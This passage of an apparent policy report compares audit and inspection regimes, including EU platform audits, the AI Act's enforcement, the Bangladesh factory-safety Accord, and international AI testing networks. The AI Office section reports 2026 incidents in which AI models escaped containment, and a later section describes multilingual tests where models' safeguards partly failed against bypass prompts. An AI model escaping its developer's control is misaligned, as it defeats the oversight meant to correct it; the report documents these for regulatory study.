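Some individual results are hard to interpret too. Wikipedia went from the only platform with no negative findings to the one with the highest share of them. Its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that opinion to every duty in the article, so one failure could count several times. The only fully positive opinion went to Stripchat, a pornography site. The Commission had opened an investigation in May 2025 into whether Stripchat did enough to protect children. The positive opinion had not settled that question,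 although an investigation doesn't prove a breach.

### What the auditors checked

Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*, reviewed how auditors handled systemic risks in all 19 first-round reports. Most auditors confirmed that the platform had a documented process for assessing risks but did not judge whether the conclusions were sound. For example, the law requires a new assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on these risks. At least three auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to conduct one, but did not say whether any particular launch should have triggered an assessment.

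Auditors had little to measure the platforms against, because the law does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Platforms set some benchmarks of their own, but KPMG found many of them ambiguous or hard to test. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) still lists the published benchmarks among the useful parts of the reports, because readers can see which standard each platform chose. Auditors in Illinois will also have little to measure AI developers against.

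The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 audits. Albert argues that they brought habits from financial auditing, including a focus on paperwork and internal controls. This criticism is only partly fair, because KPMG found that in about four-fifths of cases auditors also did "substantive" testing, examining the records or the service itself instead of relying on the company's controls.

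However, even good records may not be enough to check compliance with rules about algorithms. The DSA forbids platforms to target advertisements at children by profiling them. An auditor can read the policy and confirm that engineers have switched off the relevant setting. A stronger test would be to create accounts that behave like those of 14-year-olds and see which advertisements they receive. Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined audit reports on this rule, a ban on targeting by sensitive traits such as religion, and the duty to explain how recommendations work. They note that little is known about whether the audits establish compliance with such rules.

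Different risks also need different methods, as Dahlgren and Wagner (2025) discuss. Counting illegal posts may reasonably measure how well a platform removes them, but it would be a poor way to learn whether the platform distorts an election. Auditors often described their methods too vaguely for readers to judge whether they suited the risks.

Auditors were most cautious where the Commission already suspected a breach. The European Contact Group, an industry group of accounting firms, advised its members to give no opinion, known as a disclaimer, in many such cases. It said the Commission may have important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, nine of the 19 platforms received more than one disclaimer.

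Leaving a question to a regulator that is already investigating it may do harm, because investigations can take years and the auditor has access to the company's data and staff in the meantime. A disclaimer also spares the Commission the possible embarrassment of explaining why it had not acted on a negative opinion.

### X replaces its auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, went against the industry group's advice and gave opinions on duties that the Commission had been investigating since December 2023. These included the first round's only negative opinions on systemic risk. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of its data risks but did not give it to the auditor.

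FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving some borderline posts online while showing them to fewer people. X treated this only as a way to reduce harm, but FTI expected X to also consider whether leaving the posts up created risks.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the rules were unclear and that the Commission might reach a different conclusion. It then hired BDO, a member of the industry group, for the second audit. BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. According to KPMG, X received no negative opinions on individual duties in 2025. BDO's overall opinion was still negative because of the number of open investigations.

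Albert considers X's change of auditors a sign of audit capture. The law allowed the change, and nobody outside the company can prove why X made it. Among the 19 platforms with two audits, only X and AliExpress switched. But other audit firms can see that the harshest auditor lost its client after one year, and that the Commission did not prevent it. In Gujarat, random assignment kept companies from replacing a strict auditor.

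### Audits compared with investigations

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover under the DSA. By January 2026 it had sent 58 formal requests for information, and KPMG reports that the answers had led to 15 investigations. Three of those investigations had ended, two with binding commitments from the company and one with a fine.

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for poor transparency about advertising and for a verification badge that misled users, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The investigation began almost a year before X published its first audit, so the audit cannot have prompted it. The Commission's decision rests on its own findings, though an audit can provide background evidence. When Albert wrote in December, the Commission had still not decided whether X had broken the rules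 on systemic risk, an area where FTI had found failures a year earlier.

An investigation can also get results without a fine. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case against TikTok over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos. TikTok had launched the rewards programme in France and Spain without first assessing its risks. It suspended the rewards within days and in August promised never to bring them back to the EU. In a later case, it committed to give the public better information about the advertisements on its service.

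Audits have probably produced smaller changes across more companies. Auditors gave negative opinions on compliance with the rules for recommendation systems in the first round but none in the second. Platforms also added contact points and support for more languages, sometimes halfway through the year under audit. Nobody has separated the effect of the audits from that of the Commission's pressure or the companies' growing experience. The third round will cover more, including the commitments of platforms that have signed a code on disinformation.

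### The AI Act's rules for the most powerful models

The AI Act also uses self-assessment and a public enforcer, but it does not require an annual audit of AI developers. Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and Illinois.

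The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among the risks developers must address.

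These duties began in August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can now request documents and demand access to a model so that it or independent experts can evaluate it. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, which Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes as restricting access to the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that use AI for a purpose the Act prohibits, such as social scoring, can be fined up to 7% or €35 million.

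These fines could deter a large developer much better than those in Illinois. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million. In the earlier example, a developer could gain $20 million by skipping a safety test. Even a 10% chance of the maximum fine would cost it $30 million on average, so it would do better to run the test. However, the Commission may impose much less than the maximum.

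### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't specify what counts as adequate testing or protection. A Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025, gives more detail in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the AI Office in some other way that it complies with the law.

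Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list in August 2025. The Act still applies to all these companies if they offer their models in the EU.

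A signatory must write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, the signatory must also send the office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. The public may see only summaries of these documents. European officials can read details that would be dangerous to publish, whereas California and New York rely more on public disclosure by developers.

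The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test each model with systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own staff. There are two exceptions:

1. The developer can show that the model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the full risk assessment. A smaller version of an existing model might qualify.
2. The developer has looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and has found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

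Both exceptions are reasonable in principle. Repeating every test on a weaker model would waste the time of scarce experts, and a developer cannot hire qualified testers if none are available. But the developer makes the first judgement in each case, much as Boeing decided which changes to the 737 MAX were significant. Few organisations can test frontier models, so the second exception could apply often.

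The AI Office is trying to define who is qualified to evaluate general-purpose AI models independently. At a workshop in July 2026, it presented specialists from 19 organisations with a draft system for scoring evaluators on their expertise and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The workshop report gives only the Office's current views, so the scores are not yet a form of accreditation.

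### High-risk systems and self-certification

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems that people use for sensitive purposes. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives as examples software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who can get a loan. Before selling such a system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the law's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

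For most of these uses, the provider does the whole assessment itself, and no outsider has to approve it. A company that makes software for sorting CVs would test it, write the technical documents, sign a declaration that the software complies and attach the CE mark, also used on toys and kettles. The staff who do a conformity assessment work only for the provider, whereas Boeing's delegated employees had a duty to represent the regulator.

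Some biometric systems, such as those for recognising faces, need approval from an outside certifier if the provider has not fully applied official technical standards. AI in products that already require outside certification, such as many medical devices, goes through the existing process. The manufacturer normally chooses and pays the certifier.

New York City's law is stricter in requiring an outside auditor for CV-sorting software, but it sets no pass mark. In the EU, the provider must meet a legal standard, and national authorities can order it to fix or withdraw a system that fails.

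Those rules are not yet in force. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several technology laws. The final AI Omnibus moved the start for sensitive uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. It did not delay enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, and it added a prohibition, from December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

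National governments have also been slow to prepare. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be its contact point for enforcement. The deadline was August 2025.

### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI companies in the EU, found the Office very cooperative before August. The Office has also opened channels for complaints from the public and confidential reports from whistleblowers.

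Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how they monitor its use, and how much access they give outside evaluators. The Commission also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the company risks a fine if it still doesn't answer.

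The Office has also started to investigate the break-ins of summer 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over some documents, but the Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms the requests. The companies had to disclose every case in which a model escaped containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since. An independent panel of scientists, which the Commission appointed in June, contributed questions.

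These questions cover more than OpenAI's invitation to outside investigators, who looked at a few weeks around one incident. A formal request also makes omissions riskier for a company, because the Commission can fine it for misleading answers. The answers still depend on what the company has noticed and recorded.

The Act may not cover everything the Office wants to examine. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts the incidents outside the Act. OpenAI could argue that the model mainly responsible was a prototype it never intended to release. But another of the models was already in public use, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether an accidental escape onto the internet counts as such a test. If the exemption applies, the Office would have weak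 powers over the internal work in which many of the 2026 incidents began.

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. By early December the Office had announced no fines or orders against developers of general-purpose models. This is weak evidence of how strict it is, since a proper investigation would normally take longer than four months.

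The AI Office may not have enough people for many investigations at once. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute has far more technical staff but cannot compel a developer to do anything. The AI Office can hire outside experts, but it would compete for them with developers, which must also find evaluators under the Code.

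### Too much regulation or too little checking?

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules made it harder for Europe to compete. They had a good point about timing, because European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance. A company could have spent heavily on its own interpretation and then found that the official one differed.

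The costs are harder to establish. In 2021 the Commission estimated that, for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verifying compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, together about 5% to 9% of the price. Industry groups expected much higher costs, especially for small firms that would have to set up a quality-management system from nothing. A frontier developer can easily afford an outside evaluation, so delay matters more to it than the fee. Meta's Kaplan warned that the Code would hold back the development and release of frontier models in Europe.

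Campaign groups such as European Digital Rights have argued since the first draft that companies should not certify their own high-risk systems. A provider can also exempt its system from most of the rules by concluding that it poses no significant risk, even if the system is on the law's list of sensitive uses. New York employers exempt themselves from the hiring-software law in a similar way. The omnibus gave industry much of the delay it wanted without adding outside checks. People who lose a job or a loan because of a faulty system will wait longer for protection, which will depend mostly on providers checking their own systems.

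The AI Office is considering deeper outside checks on frontier models. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluation", in which outside evaluators work inside a developer for a long period, as Amodei proposed for Anthropic. The Office wants advice on who should judge the evaluators' qualifications, how to settle disputes over what they can examine, and when a developer may redact or delay their findings.

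The workshop cannot create new legal duties. But the AI Act requires developers to test their models with methods that reflect the state of the art, so the Office could later treat embedded evaluation as part of that requirement. Developers would probably contest that interpretation in court, especially those that never signed the Code.

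## Inspection across borders: garment factories, accounting firms and AI

The EU's AI Office can demand records from American developers because those developers want to sell in Europe. Most countries have less bargaining power. Suppose a company trains a model in California and runs it in an Irish data centre, and a criminal in another country uses it to defraud bank customers in Kenya. Kenyan officials have no way to inspect the developer, and American officials may never hear of the victims. Clothing brands in Bangladesh and American audit inspectors in China faced a similar problem. They needed to check work in a country whose government could not check it well or would not let them in.

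### Private audits before Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed 1,134 people. Most of them made clothes for foreign brands, which had been sending auditors to their suppliers since the 1990s. Walmart alone hired firms to carry out more than 9,800 factory inspections in 2011, according to GBH's *Factory Audits and Safety Don't Always Go Hand in Hand* (2013).

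Most of these checks were social audits, which compare a factory's wages, hours and working conditions with the buyer's code of conduct. A few months before the collapse, the German certification firm TÜV Rheinland did one at Phantom Apparel, a factory in the building. *More for show than safety*, by the human-rights legal group ECCHR, points out that the audit report described the construction quality as good, although assessing the structure was not part of the job. Bureau Veritas had done social audits for the Canadian retailer Loblaw. According to the court record in a later Canadian lawsuit, social auditors were not structural engineers and Loblaw had not expressly asked for a structural check. BTW Media reports that the courts dismissed the claims.

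An auditor could therefore do the agreed job and still leave a brand wrongly believing the building was safe. Auditors had trouble even with the subjects that social audits did cover. A garment worker quoted in FDRA's *Bangladesh Collapse Shows Safety Audit Shortcomings* said that owners told workers what to say to auditors.

Cracks appeared in Rana Plaza the day before it collapsed, and an engineer who saw them wanted the building closed. A bank on a lower floor kept its staff away, but the garment factories called theirs back to work. A better audit would have saved lives only if someone had used it to close the building.

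In Bangladesh, government inspectors announced their visits to garment factories in advance and had up to three years to return to a factory with violations, according to *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020). *Paradigm Shift or Business as Usual?* (Kabeer, Huq and Sulaiman, 2020) notes that some of the country's politicians owned garment factories.

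### The Accord between brands and unions

Within three weeks, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It began with 40 brands and had 220 by July 2015, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. Unions and campaigners had proposed a similar deal before the disaster. The Clean Clothes Campaign, which took part in the talks, says Gap turned that deal down in 2012 and kept its own monitoring.

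Three brand representatives and three union representatives ran the Accord, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency (Partners for Dignity & Rights, 2020). This committee appointed a chief safety inspector. *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (Bangladesh Accord, 2013) barred the inspector from also working for a company, a union or a factory. Engineers examined each factory's structure, wiring and fire exits, and the factory had to follow a repair plan with deadlines. The Accord published the inspection reports and repair plans, so a worker or a rival brand could see which repairs were late.

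The brands paid for the inspections in proportion to how much they bought from Bangladesh. They also had to make sure that factories could afford repairs. A factory that refused to make repairs first received warnings, like the lower steps of Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. If it still refused, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it.

The brands made this threat much stronger by acting together. Suppose a factory needs $500,000 of repairs and earns $200,000 a year from each of three brands. If one brand leaves and the factory replaces it after six months, the owner loses $100,000 by refusing the repairs. If all three leave and no similar buyer replaces them, the owner loses $600,000 in the first year, which is more than the repairs would have cost.

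If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration and ask a court in its home country to enforce the decision. Two global union federations brought cases against two brands in 2016. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for factory repairs. No signatory of the White House Accord faces comparable enforcement.

The inspectors checked factories against Bangladesh's own building code, so nobody had to adapt foreign rules to local buildings. The brands were enforcing a standard that the country had adopted but its government had not enforced.

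### The company-led Alliance

A group of 27 brands, nearly all North American, set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety a few months later. Like the Accord, it sent inspectors, required repairs and cut off factories that made too little progress. But its members made weaker legal commitments than the Accord's, and no unions signed it, though some had an advisory role. The government took responsibility for factories that supplied neither group.

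| | Accord | Alliance | Government programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Brands and unions equally | Brands | The state |
| What enforced repairs | Loss of orders, with arbitration against brands | Loss of orders | Government orders |
| Repairs | 89% of required repairs done | 93% of faults corrected | 14% of factories had fixed more than half |
| Factories dropped or fully repaired | Dropped those that refused repairs | 178 dropped, 428 fully repaired | 21 of 754 fully repaired |

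The Accord's figure comes from the Clean Clothes Campaign and the Alliance's from its own final report, which Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018) summarises. Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved* gives the government's figure. The three programmes counted progress differently. The government was also left with the factories that had no major foreign buyer in either group, and many of these were probably smaller and poorer. Still, the gap is very large, and it is consistent with the difference in what a factory stood to lose.

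The Alliance's 93% repair rate was similar to the Accord's, but it was achieved without unions or arbitration, which weakens the case that these made the Accord work. The Alliance may have benefited from the Accord's example, since few brands would have wanted to run the visibly weaker programme. Arbitration may also matter more later, when the public has stopped watching and brands are tempted to save money.

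Kabeer and colleagues cite an estimate that the two programmes together covered about 27% of garment factories and 45% of workers. Many of the other workers were in small factories that took subcontracted orders from larger ones. Inspections of covered factories also had gaps. The Accord was not inspecting boilers when one exploded at the Multifabs factory in 2017, killing 13 people. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Failing workers by design* adds that a TÜV Rheinland audit of the same factory did not mention the Accord's findings, which were publicly available online.

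### What happened to workers

Bossavie, Cho and Heath compared garment workers with other workers, in the main garment districts and elsewhere, before and after the collapse. The published version, *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (2023), found that working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations and wages rose by about 10%. The 2020 draft, which used a different comparison group, found a smaller improvement in conditions, of 0.45 standard deviations, and estimated that women's wages were at least 20% lower by 2016 than they would otherwise have been. Both versions found better conditions, but the estimated effect on pay depends heavily on the comparison group. Both also measure the combined effect of everything that changed after the disaster, including a higher minimum wage, so they cannot isolate the effect of the Accord.

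A randomised trial gives stronger evidence on a narrower question. Bangladeshi law requires factories to have a safety committee of workers and managers. In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau worked with the Alliance to enforce this rule at a randomly chosen half of 84 factories, through training and six months of close monitoring. Safety scores improved by 0.16 standard deviations, and the share of workers visiting the factory clinic fell by about 15%. Wages, employment and productivity did not fall. About five months later, safety scores were still better, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

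Nearly all the benefit went to well-managed factories. Badly managed ones did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. The same pressure from buyers evidently did little where managers lacked the skill to respond. Bossavie and colleagues report that factories paid for most of the repairs themselves while buyers pushed them to cut prices, and that some closed.

### The handover to a local body

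The brands and unions had promised to hand their work to the government once it had a credible regulator, but factory owners and the government wanted the Accord to leave sooner. In June 2020, after a long court case, the Accord handed over its Bangladeshi operation to a new local body, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council.

Manufacturers, brands and unions each have a third of the seats on the council's board, whereas the Accord's committee had included no factory owners. Critics worried that this change gave the inspected companies a say in running the inspections. Defenders could reply that foreign brands had no right to run a country's safety inspections forever, and that local owners were more likely to accept a body they helped govern.

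The dispute became more urgent in 2021, when the brands' legal commitments were about to expire. The two sides extended them by three months to finish negotiating, as Solidarity Center's *Unions* reports. They then signed the International Accord, which kept arbitration and assigned a separate secretariat to monitor the council. Unions therefore kept some power outside the council, where they could be outvoted. A 2023 agreement for Bangladesh is also legally binding.

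By 30 September 2026 the programme covered 1,766 factories and 248 brands, and the average factory had completed 81% of its repairs, according to the International Accord. The earlier figure was 89%. The drop could be due to the programme adding new factories, which start with all their repairs still to do, and new subjects such as boilers, so it doesn't prove that the council is more lenient. Independent engineers could settle whether it is by reinspecting a random sample of factories.

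### How American inspectors got into China

The PCAOB must inspect any accounting firm that audits a company listed in the United States, wherever the firm is. For more than a decade, the Chinese authorities refused to let it inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong (Orrick, 2022). They argued that audit papers could contain state secrets and that foreign inspections violated China's sovereignty. Americans who bought shares in companies such as Alibaba were relying on auditors whose work no American inspector had checked.

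In 2020, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required US trading in a company's shares to stop if the PCAOB could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. The law put about 200 companies at risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *China ADR-Delisting Threat Eases as US Gets Access to Audits* (2022).

China began to soften its position in April 2022 and signed an agreement with the PCAOB on 26 August. Inspectors then worked in Hong Kong from September to November (dates from National Law Review, *PCAOB'S Vacating 2021 Determination Under HFCAA Lowers the Risk of Delisting*, 2022). The agreement let the PCAOB choose which audits to examine, read unredacted papers and interview the auditors. In December it announced that it had complete access for the first time.

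The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) credits the threat of delisting with getting China to grant access. The PCAOB has reason to flatter Congress, which oversees it, but the timing supports the claim, since China gave way within two years of the law after years of failed negotiation. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, cautioned that the announcement concerned only access and covered only 2022 (DLA Piper, 2022), so China could still refuse the next year.

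In May 2023 the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four of the audits it reviewed at KPMG's firm in mainland China and in three of the four it reviewed at PwC's in Hong Kong. Eight audits are too few to judge a country's auditors, and the PCAOB tends to pick risky ones. That November it fined PwC's firms in mainland China and Hong Kong a total of $7 million because staff had shared answers to training tests, as KPMG's American staff had also done. Nobody in the United States could have established any of this without access to the firms.

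Some companies avoided the inspections by delisting. Two weeks before the August agreement, five large state-owned Chinese companies, including PetroChina, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They did not depend on American investors, so the threat of being delisted put little pressure on them. They may also have been the companies whose audit papers China most wanted to protect.

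The brands and the American government each controlled access to a market. A Bangladeshi factory needed foreign orders, and most of the Chinese companies wanted American capital. Losing either was a large F in the deterrence formula, and the brands and the American government could impose that loss without the local government's help. But they had to act together, because a factory could replace a single brand, and a delisting threat would have been weaker if another exchange had offered the same money on easier terms.

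### The international network of AI institutes

AI has an international network of testers that shares research and methods, but it cannot inspect a developer or keep a model off the market. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator.

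Its main published work is three joint tests. After a pilot in November 2024, Singapore led a test of whether models' safeguards still work in languages other than English. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the institutes took 699 English prompts on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and translated most of them into nine languages, including French and Telugu. Singapore ran the prompts on two models, and people who knew each language evaluated the answers alongside an AI judge.

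The safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though results for both models stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. In Kiswahili, Malay and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. The AI judge missed some of these cases, so human reviewers were still necessary. The institutes ran most of the tests only once, and both models are now old, so what the tests showed about method will stay useful for longer than the scores.

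Both models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The institutes therefore did not need a developer to give them access, and the exercise provides little evidence about whether the network could examine a secret model before release.

The third test, in July 2025, covered AI agents that use tools to complete tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that the institutes translated the tasks into eight languages and that AI judges scored each agent's steps as well as its final answer. The United States did not take part. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found no published exercise after this one.

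### Who adapts the tests to local conditions?

Translating prompts literally can make a safety test useless. A prompt about an English-sounding name or a Japanese celebrity may mean nothing to a Kenyan, and a scam that works in Nairobi may depend on mobile payments that a tester in London has never used. Vij and colleagues concluded that each prompt needs adapting to its language and culture.

Kenya's institute did some of this for the agent test, writing new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Adan and colleagues, who reviewed the records of all three exercises, found no sign that Kenya ever ran a model itself. Singapore and Britain led the agent test, ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring system. That system was least reliable for Kiswahili, Hindi and Telugu, and the people best placed to notice its mistakes had little control over it.

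Money does not fully explain this division of labour, since there is no record of Canada running a model either. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger part. But a Kenyan official who doubted a result might be unable to repeat the test. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

Under the Accord, foreign brands supplied the money and the threat of lost orders, while the building code and many of the engineers were local. An AI equivalent might use common tests for dangers that are the same everywhere, such as help with biological weapons, and let national institutes write, run and score tests on fraud or self-harm in their own languages.

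### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests a way to give an international body some power. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries. National regulators would inspect developers, and the organisation would check whether those regulators had good enough laws and could enforce them. Two of the paper's authors worked at Microsoft, which would be subject to such a system.

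The model is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well each country oversees its airlines, but it can't enforce those standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately judges whether foreign regulators meet them, and the United States can keep out airlines from countries whose regulators don't. Airlines that want to fly to the United States therefore have a reason to want a competent regulator at home.

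For AI, countries could ban imports of products that rely on AI from an uncertified country and refuse to export advanced chips to it. In an optional, stronger version, a country would be certified only if it wrote these bans into its own law. Governments usually have to find the political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement, but under this version the punishment would happen automatically unless they agreed to stop it. Trager and colleagues accept that such an agreement would be harder to launch than one that merely asked countries to adopt the bans.

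The design also protects secrets, because each government would examine its own developers. An international inspector who examined a frontier model might take home knowledge of how to build one. Poorer countries could ask the organisation to carry out their inspections. Each government could choose how to apply the standards to suit local conditions.

But a country that relies on another country's regulator also accepts that regulator's mistakes. Other countries accepted the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX, though several grounded the plane after the second crash without waiting for the FAA. A system for AI would also need to let countries act on new evidence after they have accepted a certificate.

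The main penalty may also be too severe to use. A ban on every product that relied on a country's AI could harm thousands of businesses because of one reckless developer. Aviation regulators have a milder option. The FAA usually lets airlines from a country that fails its review keep their existing American routes but not add new ones. An AI organisation would need similarly limited penalties, such as barring only new models.

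### Rivalry, open models and conflicting rules

Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and each country would have to trust the other's regulator. Even in accounting, the PCAOB insisted on reading the audit papers itself instead of trusting China's regulator, and it took a decade to get them. A government would guard the weights of a frontier model much more closely than an audit file. Trager and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation, and proposed starting with a smaller group of countries if necessary.

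A smaller group would have less to threaten China with. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China for national-security reasons, so it can't easily offer those chips as a reward for accepting inspections. China has no reason to believe that a safety certificate would end the restrictions. It has also proposed an international AI organisation based in Shanghai. Companies and governments could then choose between two systems, as a company can choose between two stock exchanges.

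Open-weight models weaken the threat of exclusion from a market. Officials can stop an airliner when it lands at an airport, but anyone with an internet connection can copy a model's weights, remove the safeguards and run the model at home. A ban could still reach large businesses that sell products based on an uncertified model and cloud companies that host it, but it could hardly reach a criminal with a downloaded copy. Inspection of these models is therefore most useful before release, while the developer is still training them in a large data centre that a government can find. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to license data centres as well as developers for this reason.

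Countries would also have to agree on which models to inspect. Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ computing operations as a possible threshold, a tenth of the EU's figure and a hundredth of California's. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the twenty define the general-purpose AI they regulate, but only the EU and South Korea add a numerical threshold. Almost all of the twenty address the same subjects in similar terms but differ on nearly everything else. They might therefore agree fairly quickly on what an audit should cover, but take years to agree on what counts as passing.

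### Accepting each other's audits

Under mutual recognition, an audit that satisfies one country also satisfies the others. Without it, a developer might need separate audits of the same safeguards in Illinois, Brussels and Seoul. Makers of electrical equipment already have such a system. The International Electrotechnical Commission has testing bodies review each other, and participating countries may not demand duplicate tests.

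If countries recognise each other's audits, companies may look for the most lenient auditor. The developer in the earlier example gains $20 million by skipping a safety test and faces a 50% chance of a check and a $200 million fine. Suppose five countries recognise each other's audits, and auditors in four of them find and report 80% of breaches while auditors in the fifth report 10%. If the developer can choose, it will go to the fifth country. Its expected fine then falls from $80 million to $10 million in all five countries, and skipping the test becomes profitable even though four of them have good auditors. Separate audits in all five would almost certainly catch the breach, provided the auditors did not all make the same mistakes, so some of the duplication that companies complain about is useful.

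In the EU, a medical device manufacturer can choose among approved certifiers in different member states, and the certificate is valid in all of them. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a hip implant with a dangerous design and found a certifier in Slovakia willing to approve it. The EU later tightened its supervision of certifiers.

Countries could keep most of the savings by recognising audits only if the developer did not choose the auditor, as in the Gujarat experiment. They could also repeat a random sample of each other's audits and stop recognising those from a country whose auditors kept missing problems. The "no undercut" policy of export-control groups, under which a member does not sell what another member has refused to sell, is also worth copying. An equivalent for AI audits would stop a developer that had failed in one country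 from quietly getting a pass in another.

Recognition also makes more sense for some findings than for others. One good audit of whether a developer protects its model weights from theft could serve both Kenya and the UK, because the answer doesn't depend on the country. But Kenya could not use a test of the model's safeguards in English to learn how the model behaves in Kiswahili.
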